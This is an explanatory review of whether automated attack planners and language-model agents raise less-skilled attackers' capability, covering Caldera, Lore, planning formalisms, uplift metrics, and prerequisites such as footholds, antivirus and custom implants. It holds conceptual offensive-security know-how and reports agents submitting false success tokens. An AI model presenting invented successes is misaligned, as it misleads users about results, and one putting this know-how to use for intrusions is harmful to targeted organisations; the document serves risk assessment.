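# Do automated attack planners make less-skilled attackers more capable? The claim and how it is tested

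## Attack planners, less-skilled attackers and the meaning of uplift

An automated attack planner is software that selects and orders the steps of a computer intrusion. Some planners use classical planning, a branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Newer ones use a language model instead. Security teams adopted the early planners for adversary emulation, the authorised imitation of real attackers to test an organisation's defences. Caldera, a free tool from the US non-profit MITRE, is one example.

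Planning an intrusion normally takes training and practice. If software does the planning, a person with neither might be able to carry out attacks that used to require an expert. Both makers and critics of these tools have made this claim. How true it is depends on how much of the work the planner takes over and on what the same person could have done without it.

### The stages of an intrusion

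MITRE also keeps ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods. The fifteen goals it lists are a convenient way to describe an intrusion step by step.

Suppose someone wants to steal a company's customer records. They gather information about its staff and systems (reconnaissance) and acquire what they need for the attack, such as a rented server (resource development). They get into the network, perhaps with a deceptive email (initial access), and run their own program on a machine there (execution). They then make sure they can keep access to this first machine, called the foothold (persistence), and set up a way to send it commands (command and control).

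The foothold is usually not the machine that holds the records. So the attacker learns how the network is laid out (discovery), steals account names and passwords (credential access), gains higher permissions (privilege escalation) and moves from machine to machine (lateral movement). Meanwhile, they try to make their actions look normal (stealth) or break the tools that would detect them (defense impairment). When they reach the records, they gather them (collection) and copy them out of the network (exfiltration). Another attacker might encrypt or destroy the data instead (impact). The whole sequence, from first access to final goal, is called the attack chain.

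MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* call each of these goals a tactic, such as getting hold of passwords. A technique is a way of reaching the goal, such as copying passwords out of a computer's memory, and a procedure is a specific implementation of a technique, such as copying them with a particular program. The catalogue now holds 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The same release, in April 2026, split the defense evasion tactic into stealth and defense impairment, so earlier studies use the old name and count fewer tactics.

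The tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may skip several, because an attacker's aims change along the way. The attacker therefore needs a plan. At any moment several techniques might work on the current machine, and much of an intruder's skill lies in choosing a sequence that advances the attack.

Classical planners mostly do this job in the later part of the chain. In *SoK*, Zilberman, Puzis and colleagues (2020) compared eleven open-source emulation tools, including Caldera, for testing what happens after a break-in. They left out initial access and execution, reasoning that other penetration-testing tools mainly cover those. A person who runs such a planner usually has to supply the initial foothold. Language models can be assigned more of the chain. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave them challenges that covered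 complete attack chains.

The word "agent" has two meanings in this literature. In Caldera's documents and the survey by Zilberman and colleagues, an agent is the program that sits on a target machine and carries out the planner's orders. "Implant" is a clearer name for it. An AI agent, as Sperisen and colleagues use the term, is a language model that runs tools and acts over many steps, supported by software (scaffolding) that gives it those tools, a memory and some structure. One attack may involve both, with the AI agent choosing the steps and an implant executing them. The distinction matters when interpreting results, because if antivirus software deletes the implant, the attack stalls however good the plan was.

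### Who counts as less skilled

A less-skilled attacker, or novice, is someone without the training to plan and carry out an intrusion unaided. Many people fit this definition, and there are several scales for sorting them.

Section *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication* of STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats, defines seven levels of attacker skill. The lowest, "none", describes someone with average computer skills who can do random damage by running tools they do not understand. A "minimal" attacker, or script kiddie, uses well-known programs and scripts to look for weaknesses. An "intermediate" attacker uses attack toolkits proficiently and knows about as much as an IT professional. "Advanced" attackers write their own tools for publicly known flaws. Above them are experts, then well-funded teams that discover new flaws, and finally states that can plant weaknesses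 in products before anyone buys them. The scale treats skill separately from resources because the two don't always go together, as when a clumsy attacker has a crime ring's money.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scale, which Nevo and colleagues devised in 2024. It grades operations from OC1, for amateur attempts, to OC5, for the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

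Researchers who run experiments tend to set their own threshold for "less-skilled", and these thresholds vary widely. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a single novice through capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which players retrieve a hidden token from a deliberately vulnerable system. This novice was new to such contests but was a skilled IT professional, whose computer skills STIX would rate as intermediate. Sperisen and colleagues have in mind anyone who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, divided their 157 participants into skill tiers and reported novices and technical participants separately. *Script Kiddie Uplift* reports on 38 novices who tried tasks a script kiddie might attempt. A gain for "novices" in one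 of these studies may be weak evidence of a gain for the novices in another.

Novices also differ in their skill with AI. Someone who knows nothing about networks may have spent a year directing coding agents or may never have opened a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers describe participants by AI literacy as well as subject expertise.

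### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the gain in what an attacker achieves with a tool, compared with the same attacker using the best alternative without it. For a single task it comes to a subtraction:

uplift = chance of success with the tool − chance of success with the best alternative

Uplift compares what the same person can do with and without the tool, which is hard to measure because a first attempt at a task teaches something that helps with the second. Researchers get round this with a randomised trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the tool and compare the averages. SecurityBrief UK reported that Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams and found that, over an equal period, the teams with AI got through as many as 1.4 times more tasks. Unless the teams were randomly assigned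 to use AI, some of the gap may come from other differences between them.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* documents several conflicting definitions of "uplift". Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, have applied the term to any increase in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next. A higher score for a new model does not by itself show that anyone can do more with it.

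Whether a planner provides uplift can depend on what the attacker would use without it. Someone without a planner still has a search engine, tutorials and many free attack tools. With some money, they can also buy stolen passwords, access to a network that another criminal has already entered, or ransomware for rent. The two lowest levels on the STIX scale describe people who run other people's tools, so a novice with no tools is a poor stand-in for the attackers in question. Sperisen and colleagues make the same point about script kiddies, who until recently needed malicious code from more skilled programmers even to exploit known flaws. For them, a planner's value is what it adds to code they could have downloaded anyway, which may be a lot if the code needs adapting to each target, or close to nothing.

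Studies set this baseline in different ways. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than hacking, compares an unreleased model with what people can do using the internet. Murray and colleagues' baseline is attackers who make negligible or no use of AI, and they estimate it from threat intelligence and past cases. That baseline should already include ordinary criminal tools and services, since real attackers were using them.

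A baseline without AI becomes less realistic over time, because an attacker who lacks the newest planner in late 2026 can still use last year's public models. Comparing the newest tool with an older model measures what the latest release adds, which will usually be less than the total contribution of AI measured against no AI at all. AI is also so easy to get that people in the control group may secretly use it, which makes the measured uplift too small if the tool helps.

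### Doing more, and doing something new

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the speed and scale of attacks. Capability uplift is clearest when someone can now do what was impossible for them before, not just do more of what they could already do or do it faster. The claim about less-skilled attackers is mainly about capability, though a large rise in throughput could do just as much damage.

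Murray and colleagues divide uplift more finely, into three kinds. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift is a larger number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. Volume uplift corresponds to throughput. Target uplift is closer to capability, and efficacy uplift can be either, depending on whether the chance of success started near zero.

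Whether an experiment shows a gain in capability or in throughput can depend on its time limit. A novice might need twelve hours to finish a task alone and six with a planner. With no time limit, the planner doubles their speed. With a limit of eight hours, which Sperisen and colleagues say participants had for RAND's harder challenges, the same novice fails alone and succeeds with the planner, which looks like a new capability. Real attackers have no fixed deadline, but they do give up, so neither interpretation is simply wrong.

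The unit of measurement also matters. *Script Kiddie Uplift* counts how many steps of a task people complete, and finds that participants who had code to help them got nearly one step further on average. Counting steps picks up progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss, but an attacker who completes all but the last step may still gain nothing.

Even with a pass-or-fail score, two common ways of expressing a gain can rank the same results in opposite orders. The numbers below are invented.

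| Invented group | Success with best alternative | Success with planner | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novices | 2% | 6% | 4 | 3.0 |
| Trained technicians | 40% | 60% | 20 | 1.5 |

The planner tripled the novices' success rate and raised the technicians' by half, so the novices gained more in relative terms. In percentage points, however, the technicians gained five times as much, with 200 extra successes per 1,000 attempts compared with 40 for the novices.

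Estimating the number of extra break-ins requires both the percentage-point increase and the number of attempts. If novices made 10,000 attempts and technicians 1,000, the novices would account for 400 extra successes and the technicians for 200, even though each novice attempt gained less. The ratio better shows how much the success rate has risen relative to where it started, but it becomes unstable when the starting rate is low. With 50 people in each condition, 2% is one person and 6% is three. If one more novice succeeded by chance without the planner, the novices' ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5, while one more success among the technicians would lower theirs only from 1.5 to about 1.4. If nobody succeeds without the tool, the ratio is undefined.

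Published results come in both forms. Aguirre and colleagues, for example, report completion gains in percentage points and speed gains as ratios. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the effect in its original units with a standardised measure and a confidence interval, and naming the people, the task and the comparison condition each time. The statement that a tool "triples" novices' success, on its own, omits most of this information.

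### The kinds of evidence

The designs of the planners show which decisions the software can make for a person. Documentation and technical tests show what that person must still provide, such as a foothold or an implant that the target's defences will not remove. Experiments with human participants come closest to measuring uplift directly, since they can compare what people achieve with and without AI. Tests that give AI agents a novice's instructions show how far the software gets when the person contributes almost nothing.

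Trials on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for training and testing, test whether success carries over to a more realistic setting, sometimes with a defender who detects the attack and responds. Investigations of real intrusions can establish whether people with little apparent skill have already broken into systems this way. Records of banned accounts, incident reports and criminal forums give some idea of how common that is. Expert estimates and risk models cover how much harm the gains could cause in total and at what level of capability AI developers should act.

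## How automated planning could stand in for skill

MITRE began work on Caldera in 2015 because realistic security tests were too expensive for many organisations. Red teams, groups of experts who attack a network with its owner's permission, usually run these tests. In 2016 Applebaum, Miller and colleagues, who designed Caldera's first planner, wrote that cost, the difficulty of repeating a test and the expertise required made it hard to use red teams regularly. Their program would do the red team's work after the break-in. Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis (2022) argued in *CALDERA* that automation could lower the barrier to entry for running these tests, with staff supervising the software instead of directing every step.

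David Hunt, who led Caldera's development around 2019, went further in an article on MITRE's website, saying that "the skill level of the people using the tool doesn't matter". He was talking about defenders who run repeatable tests on their own networks. They can install the implant on a company machine themselves, while an attacker has to break in first. But if software can choose the steps for an administrator who has no training in attack, it could also choose them for an untrained intruder. Caldera is also free to anyone, and in 2026 MITRE contributed it to the Apache Incubator, the entry programme of a large open-source foundation.

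### The planning problem

In 2018 Miller, Alford and colleagues, in *Automated Adversary Emulation*, wrote down the problem that a planner like Caldera's has to solve. It has four parts:

- P, a set of propositions, which are statements about the network that are either true or false, such as "the attacker controls machine 1";
- A, a set of actions, each with preconditions (propositions that must be true before the action can run) and effects (propositions that will be true afterwards);
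- I, the starting state;
- G, the goal.

A solution is a sequence of actions that begins in I and ends with every proposition in G as the attacker wants it.

Suppose a tool has four actions. Action A needs only the foothold and makes B possible. B makes C possible, and C reaches the goal. D also needs only the foothold and makes C possible, but it may fail. By matching effects to preconditions, the planner finds two routes to the goal, A–B–C and D–C. It needs no model of what the actions mean, and the person running it doesn't need to know either. The claim that planners make less-skilled attackers more capable starts from this lack of required knowledge.

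A planner with complete information could work out the whole route before the attack began, but attackers don't have complete information. Miller and colleagues distinguish bounded uncertainty, where the attacker can list the possible outcomes in advance, from unbounded uncertainty, where the attacker can't. For example, D will either work or fail, so a plan can include a branch for each outcome. But an action that looks for user accounts may find none, or several that the attacker has never heard of, some useful immediately and others useless for now.

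At step i the attacker therefore works with a smaller set, Fᵢ, which contains only the propositions the attacker knows to exist. The attacker may not know whether these are true. For example, an attacker who has just discovered Joe's account can consider whether Joe is an administrator, but could not have planned around that question before the discovery. Miller and colleagues conclude that the attacker's problem is to choose the best action now, given what might follow, and then reassess.

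Caldera's planner at the time worked in a loop. It recorded what it knew, worked out which actions were possible, built candidate plans of a limited length and scored them. Then it ran only the first action of the best plan, read the result and started again. The score came from a reward R for each action:

score = R(first action) + R(second action)/2 + R(third action)/3 + …

Rewards that come sooner count for more. In the example, suppose C has a reward of 1,000 and the other actions have a reward of 1 each (invented numbers). D–C scores 1 + 1,000/2 = 501, and A–B–C scores 1 + 1/2 + 1,000/3, or about 335. So the planner tries D first and turns to A if D fails. A novice following a tutorial that began with D might well have stopped when it failed.

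Earlier research planners often required a map of the network, which its owner might have but an outsider would not. MITRE's team designed a planner that discovers these details as it runs, so that defenders wouldn't have to enter them. That also makes it better suited to an outsider.

*Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025) describes a newer planner for Caldera that works on the same principle. The user names a goal, and the planner values each action by how close it comes to that goal. By default, the final action in a chain of three is worth 1,000, the one before it 401 and the first 161. In the main test, the researchers gave the planner a goal and a range of network addresses, and it chose from more than 1,700 actions. When one action failed to find a password, the planner chose another that could supply it, and it took over the Windows network's central account system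 in about 12.5 minutes.

The network was small and had deliberately weak settings. The researchers had also added 22 actions modelled on a known attack campaign, including the ones needed to reach the goal. The test is good evidence that a planner can find a route when one exists and someone has supplied the necessary actions, but much weaker evidence of how a planner would perform on networks nobody has prepared for.

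Longer attack routes are harder to find. Miller and colleagues reported that Caldera had fully compromised laboratory networks, but they had not run rigorous trials. The search also grew very rapidly as plans got longer. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are 1,000 possible three-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans.

### From hand-written actions to language models

A planner can only combine actions that someone has described to it. People wrote these descriptions by hand for Caldera, and Alford and colleagues explain that new actions arrived faster than the team could fully specify their preconditions and effects. By 2022, the planners supplied with Caldera therefore no longer searched for a route to a goal. They ran the available actions in a fixed order of priority or in stages that imitated the phases of an attack. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues found that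 most of Caldera's actions have conditions that a planner can use. According to *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (2026), however, Caldera and similar tools generally lack the causal logic to link separate actions into a full attack.

In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* (2026), Holm and Helgeson measured how much the quality of a planner and its actions can matter. They ran Caldera, two other public tools and Lore, developed at their own institute, the Swedish Defence Research Agency, on a simulated network of 56 machines. Each run lasted six hours and began from a foothold, with no endpoint defences. On average, Lore compromised 97% of the machines and Caldera 7%, while the other two compromised none.

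Caldera succeeded only when it started with administrator rights over the Windows workstations. It could not use the passwords it collected to log in to other machines. In the runs that began on a Linux machine, it started about 200 implants on that one machine and repeated the same commands on each. Lore had about 6,000 actions, compared with 162 in Caldera's recommended set. Lore also used machine learning to decide which possible action to try first, but Holm and Helgeson thought its hand-written rules mattered far more, because they made the necessary actions possible.

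The comparison favoured Lore, which had prior exposure to similar networks. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that a novice's results depend heavily on which planner they have, and Lore is not public.

Language models offered a way to avoid the hand-writing. *AUTOATTACKER* (Xu, Stokes and colleagues, 2024), an early system, completed all 14 of its laboratory attack tasks with GPT-4, but failed at most of them with older and smaller models. Xu and colleagues predicted that attacks on organisations could turn from rare, expert-led events into "frequent, automated operations requiring no expertise".

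Later systems divide the work in different ways. *From Sands to Mansions* (2024) presents AURORA, in which a language model reads the documentation of existing attack tools and turns it into actions with preconditions and effects. The resulting library has 5,555 actions, far more than a small team could easily describe by hand. A classical planner then puts the actions in order.

In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the actions itself, based on reports of past attacks. Caldera ran them, and the model revised the ones that failed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 69.6% of the steps worked on the first attempt and 84.2% after up to three rounds of revision. Preparing an attack of about 27 steps took a little over three minutes and cost 35 cents.

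Repair mattered even more when Choi and colleagues tried their system on ten of the reports that AURORA's developers had used. Its newly written actions worked only 32.9% of the time at first, compared with 60.7% for AURORA's ready-made ones. After repair, they worked 65.2% of the time. Trial and error by the model had made up for the lack of a tested library. But a person still had to describe the target, including its addresses, software and user accounts, and the researchers had switched off its endpoint defences. An outside attacker would have to discover most of that information during the attack.

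Other systems leave nearly everything to an AI agent. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into planning the next step, executing it, and turning the output into something the planner can use. In several older systems, people did some of this themselves, such as typing in the commands the software suggested. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Code, a general coding agent, needed the least human help and substantially outperformed the earlier specialised systems on a set of deliberately vulnerable programs. When they added a classical planner to keep track of the attack, success rates rose by over 20% and both time and cost fell by more than half.

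### The claim as five premises

The argument that planners make less-skilled attackers more capable can be written as follows.

1. Much of what separates a skilled intruder from a novice is planning: choosing the steps, ordering them and keeping track of what each one reveals.
2. Software can do this planning well enough to reach the attacker's goal.
3. The software also has working actions, or can write them, so its user doesn't need to understand them.
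4. The same user would achieve less with the best alternative.
5. The user can manage whatever the software leaves undone.

If all five hold, the planner provides uplift. They can also hold for some attacks and fail for others.

A study of AI systems indirectly supports the idea that planning is a large part of the skill. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined 200 failed attempts by such systems. In 42% of them, the system lacked a tool or some knowledge, or used a tool wrongly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but planned badly or lost track of what it had found. Missing tools and knowledge explained 68% of failures where one to three steps were enough, while planning and memory explained 79% where an attack took five to ten steps. Deng and colleagues note that human testers handle such problems with intuition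 built up from experience. People may fail for different reasons than software does, but if novices show a similar pattern, a planner would help them most with long attacks.

Planning software has also been weakest on long attacks. A classical planner orders steps reliably and keeps every recorded fact, but it needs its information in a fixed form. A language model can interpret an unfamiliar error message, but it may lose track of a password it found an hour earlier or put all its effort into a dead end. Wang and colleagues found that combining the two helps. Deng and colleagues got a similar improvement by making their agent estimate how difficult each route was before committing to it. Their system compromised four of the five machines in a test network, while earlier systems compromised at most two.

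*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 specialised systems and two general coding agents. On a challenge that required exploiting several flaws in combination, only about 17% of the runs they examined completed the chain. *MazeRunner* (August 2026) still listed planning errors, forgotten information and giving up too early among the reasons for failure, alongside faulty code and failed searches for information.

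Some system errors may hinder a novice more than an expert. Eight of the 13 specialised systems that Peng and colleagues tested reported a false token on at least one challenge, in effect claiming a success that had not happened. An expert would probably check, but a novice may not know how and could abandon an attack that was about to work. Developers are trying to reduce this dependence on the user. For instance, *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects invented commands and stores the details that later steps will need.

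These failure rates will probably fall soon. When Deng and colleagues moved five systems from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the share of web challenges solved rose from 27–39% to 40–49%, and both models are now old. The planning premise already holds for short attacks on weak targets. Whether it holds for long attacks depends on the model, but the case for it is getting stronger.

### Where the expertise went

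Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues write that their planner allows the compromise of a target "without extensive security expertise". But they also point out that anyone who adds a new action must understand it well enough to state its conditions, and that it would take an expert in attack to equip the tool with more sophisticated techniques and custom implants. On this account, the expertise has moved from the person who runs the tool to the person who builds it.

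For a novice, that may be good enough. One expert can write an action that thousands of people use, if the expert releases it. Lore's owners keep its code private, and Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues left the 22 actions from their main experiment out of the public version. A novice who uses the published planner therefore doesn't have the full version that succeeded in the test.

Language models make it harder to withhold expertise in this way. The general coding agents in Peng and colleagues' comparison scored 72 and 69 with only simple instructions, more than most of the specialised systems. Three of the six systems with a built-in library of security knowledge did better after the researchers removed it, because its contents often led them in the wrong direction. Much of the knowledge that a tool's builder used to supply now seems to come with the model, which learned it from material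 experts wrote.

The builder's knowledge still has some value. Peng and colleagues found that a well-maintained collection of tested code still helped with publicly known flaws, where systems often identified the right flaw but couldn't write working code for it. Deng and colleagues built attack patterns from experts into their own agent, but they found that differences between systems shrank as the underlying models improved. A novice with a strong general model may soon do nearly as well without a specialist's tool as with one.

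### Skill, ability and the script kiddie

In his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that skill and ability meant the same thing for most of history, until computers separated them. Skill is roughly what a person knows how to do, and ability is what they can get done.

Schneier's example of skill is L0pht, a hacker group whose members told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He thinks some of that was bravado, but doing serious damage did require skill then. Script kiddies relied on ready-made tools that gave them ability without much skill, and the number of potential attackers grew as those tools spread. Schneier expects AI to widen the gap between ability and skill dramatically, since most current models can carry out attacks with little direction. He adds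 that all of them do better when skilled attackers use them.

This history makes the claim about planners more plausible, because software has given unskilled people new abilities before. It also means that a planner must add to what novices can already do with the script kiddie's tools to count as uplift. A typical tool performs one or a few actions, and its user decides which tools to run, in what order, and what to do with the results. A planner can make those decisions for the user.

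Until recently, few free tools could discover and attack networked machines without an operator's guidance. Holm and Helgeson searched the code-sharing site GitHub for such software and narrowed 23,257 projects to five candidates, two of which proved unsuitable for testing. The other three were Caldera and the two tools that compromised nothing. A planner that worked well would have been a large improvement on what a novice could download at the time of those tests, in late 2024. Such an improvement is harder to achieve now that the alternatives include general coding agents, which plan reasonably well themselves.

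Schneier also worries that people who get an ability from a machine skip the years of professional training that teach ethics along with skill. Doctors and engineers know how to do terrible harm, but they have had that training. If he is right, even a modest gain for novices could matter more than the same gain for professionals. His essay includes no data on how novices with such tools behave.

### What the planner leaves to the attacker

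A person supplies the goal for every planner described here. The software can look for a route to a company's customer records, but someone has to choose that company and decide that its records are worth taking. Even Lore's operators usually schedule the destructive steps of an exercise by hand to suit the scenario.

With the classical planners, attackers also still have to gain initial access largely on their own. Caldera starts from a foothold the attacker already has. Bounty Hunter can try to gain one, but only with short sequences of actions that someone has prepared for particular weaknesses. If the target has none of those weaknesses, Bounty Hunter can't gain the foothold it needs to start.

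Stealth fits poorly into the planning problem. Miller and colleagues assume that facts about the network change only when the attacker changes them, and that no action undoes what an earlier one achieved, so their model cannot represent a defender who resets a stolen password or removes an implant. The planner can detect that an action has failed and try another, but it doesn't account for the risk of being caught. Bounty Hunter can favour actions that are harder to detect, but only after someone has run the actions in a test environment and measured how many log entries and alerts they produce. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues say that this does not make the emulated attacker any stealthier than the techniques it already has.

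Turning access into money takes skills that none of these planners model. A thief needs a buyer for the data, and an extortionist needs a victim who will pay and a way to collect the payment without being identified. How much this holds a novice back depends on what they want. Someone who buys access from another criminal and only wants to cause damage needs far less skill of their own than someone who must find a way in and hopes to collect a ransom.

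## What the tools need first: disabled defences, a foothold and custom implants

A planner needs an implant on the target machine to carry out its commands. According to MITRE's *Troubleshooting* guide, an operation needs at least one running implant, and the firewall has to let that machine connect to the Caldera server. A company testing its own network can arrange both, but an intruder has to do so on someone else's machine.

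Caldera's lack of help with the break-in may be partly a safeguard. According to *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026), Caldera leaves out some techniques, especially for initial access, to prevent misuse. In its simulated attacks on an industrial network, that project installed an implant on each victim machine in place of a break-in.

### What counted as easy

Zilberman and colleagues wrote their 2020 survey to help security teams choose among eleven free emulation tools, so they graded each tool partly on how much trouble it would cause. Three of their criteria matter for novices. The first is which defences someone must switch off before the tool will work (none, the antivirus software or the firewall). The second is whether the tool needs other software or special privileges on the target, such as administrator rights. The third is how much security expertise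 the operator needs, rated low or high.

A tool earns the "low" grade if someone without security knowledge can launch its built-in attacks immediately or by following step-by-step instructions. The grade doesn't cover adding new attacks, because Zilberman and colleagues assumed that this requires expertise. Their questionnaire describes the imagined operator as someone comfortable with technology but without security expertise, such as a software engineer or computer science student. That person is well above the bottom of the STIX scale of attacker skill. A review panel answered the questionnaire on the novice's behalf. Since the survey left out initial access, a tool could get a good grade without helping anyone break in.

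Caldera ranked among the three easiest tools to operate, as did Infection Monkey, a free tool that spreads through a network like a worm. Zilberman and colleagues recommended both for a technically minded beginner, but both needed antivirus software switched off on the machines that ran their implants.

Other tools could work on defended machines but needed a more knowledgeable operator. Red Team Automation, a collection of scripts, could run most of its attacks with the target's security software on, but using it effectively required knowing the Python programming language. Metasploit, a popular toolkit with a large library of code for exploiting known flaws, had few prerequisites on the target, but its operator needed extensive security knowledge even to launch the built-in attacks. Metasploit was also the tool in the survey that concentrated on breaking in, which attackers must do before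 they can use Caldera. A novice who followed the survey's advice and chose Caldera would therefore have needed a more demanding tool, or someone else's help, to break in first.

Caldera has a reputation for being easy to use, and Landauer, Mayer and colleagues (2024) gave it the highest usability score of the nine free tools they tried in *Red Team Redemption*. It scored only 36 points out of 57, though, and most of the others got around 20. Common faults included interfaces that offered little guidance and functions that worked in one interface but not in another.

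None of these grades measures whether an attack succeeds. In Holm and Helgeson's tests, Infection Monkey was one of the two tools that compromised nothing. The researchers also had to repair Caldera before they could test it properly, because a fault stopped its planner after about an hour. They think people who want good results from Caldera typically have to write their own actions and planners, which is work that the survey's "low" grade doesn't include.

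### The dispute over Caldera and antivirus

MITRE has contradicted the survey on one point. In the same article in which David Hunt said that the operator's skill didn't matter, he said that Caldera, unlike many other tools, "doesn't require you to turn off your antivirus programs". He called such a requirement unrealistic on a working network. MITRE published the article around 2019, roughly the same period as the survey.

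The two accounts may describe different versions. MITRE's *CALDERA 2.0* says a 2019 rewrite gave the program two modes. The older one ran only on Windows and needed an implant on every machine under test, plus a separate remote-access program. The newer one could start from a single, simpler implant on Windows, Linux or a Mac. Zilberman and colleagues describe a Windows-only tool, which suggests they examined the older mode, while Hunt could have been talking about the newer one.

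But Hunt also praises Caldera for adapting its commands to what it finds during an attack, which only the older mode could do when the newer one first came out. Users also still had to change the target's defences after the older mode was gone. Landauer and colleagues tested a much later version, partly on Windows 10 and 11, and found that installing its implant required exceptions in the firewall and antivirus software. The version alone therefore can't explain the conflict.

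Timing could explain some of the disagreement. Caldera's code is public and antivirus companies constantly update their products, so a product might have missed the implant one year and detected it the next. Both statements could then have been true when written. This is a guess, since neither the survey nor the 2024 comparison tracked one version of the implant over time.

A difference in meaning seems more likely. An exception tells antivirus software to ignore one program while still checking everything else. The survey's criterion had no separate value for exceptions, so a tool that needed one could easily have been grouped with tools that needed the antivirus software off. In the 2024 comparison, which does separate the two, Caldera needed exceptions and Infection Monkey needed the defences disabled. If Caldera also needed exceptions in 2019, Hunt was right that a company could leave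 its antivirus software on, and the survey was right that Caldera wouldn't work with unchanged defences.

The difference matters to a company, because an exception leaves its machines protected against everyone else. An intruder gains very little from a tool that needs only an exception, because making an exception, like shutting the defences down completely, requires control over them, and the intruder doesn't have that control at the start of an attack.

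### The need for a custom implant

If nobody changes the defences, the attacker needs an implant that works in spite of them. The standard one is a poor choice because Caldera could not avoid detection when Orbinato, Feliciano and colleagues (2023) tested it against five popular antivirus products in *Laccolith*. They write that customising an emulation tool for a particular product takes "considerable skills" and development effort, and that the result tends to go out of date.

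This expertise is different from planning, and a classical planner does not supply it. A novice could try to get a custom implant from an expert, just as novices get attack code from experts now. But an implant is harder to share than a good way of ordering the steps of an attack, which stays useful even when thousands of people know it. If thousands of people used the same implant, antivirus companies would probably obtain it and learn to recognise it. The expert would have to keep replacing it, and the novice would depend on the expert for as long as the attacks went on.

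A working implant doesn't guarantee that the later steps will work either. *LMDG* (2025) describes a dataset of attacks for training detection software, recorded on Windows 10, Windows 11 and Windows Server 2022. Three of the seven attempts to move from one machine to another succeeded and four failed, possibly because of the advanced security mechanisms in these versions of Windows. Seven attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that current, ordinary software can block an attacker who is already inside the network.

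### Why prerequisites limit uplift

These requirements limit how much a planner can add, and the limit is simple to calculate. Suppose an attack needs a foothold, a working implant and a good plan. Then

chance of success = F × M × P

where F is the chance of gaining a foothold, M is the chance that the implant works once the attacker has one, and P is the chance that the plan reaches the goal once both are in place. P can't be higher than 100%, so the chance of success can't be higher than F × M, however good the planner is. If the planner raises P from P₀ to P₁ and changes nothing else, its uplift is

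uplift = F × M × (P₁ − P₀)

In the table below, a planner raises a novice's chance of planning the attack successfully from 10% to 80%. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented target | Foothold (F) | Working implant (M) | Success without planner | Success with planner | Success with a perfect plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Authorised test | 100% | 100% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Poorly defended company | 40% | 70% | 2.8% | 22.4% | 28% |
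| Well-defended company | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1% |

The same planner raises the novice's chance of success by 70 percentage points in the authorised test, about 20 against the poorly defended company and less than one against the well-defended company. The novice becomes eight times as likely to succeed in all three cases, so that ratio does not show the effect of the prerequisites.

Holm and Helgeson's experiment corresponds to the first row, because its conditions effectively set F and M to 100%. Much of the gap they found between Lore and Caldera would disappear on a network where neither tool could get started.

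The formula also suggests that experts may gain more than novices from the same planner, because it helps most when the attacker can already do the parts of the attack that it leaves out. An expert attacking the well-defended company might have a 50% chance of a foothold and an 80% chance of a working implant. This expert already plans well, so the planner raises P only from 60% to 80%. Overall success still rises from 24% to 32%, a gain of eight percentage points, which is more than ten times the novice's gain against the same company. With other numbers, the novice could gain more.

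But the limit applies to a single attempt, and automation makes it easier to try again. Suppose the novice doesn't care which company they break into and attacks 100 well-defended ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% without the planner and 55% with it. The limit therefore protects a particular company much better than it protects companies in general. In practice, the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because one antivirus update could stop the same implant at all 100 companies.

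The formula also assumes that the planner affects only P. A planner that chose which machine to attack first, or that found its own way in, would raise F or M as well, and so raise the limit.

### Conditions that an intruder may find or avoid

The prerequisites in these reviews come from authorised tests. Orbinato and colleagues state the usual assumption that the organisation's administrators oversee the exercise and can grant privileges when needed. Testers therefore have little reason to spend weeks solving a problem that an administrator can quickly remove. When a tool's makers tell users to switch off antivirus software, they are leaving the problem of getting past it to someone else. The instruction isn't evidence that an attack on a defended machine would fail.

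An intruder may also find a target that already meets the conditions. If a machine has no antivirus software, or software that nobody has updated for years, no administrator has to disable its defences first. The planner's gain was almost 30 times as large against the poorly defended company in the table as against the well-defended one. How much planners help novices in practice therefore depends heavily on how many targets are poorly defended, which neither Zilberman and colleagues nor the later reviews of these tools measured.

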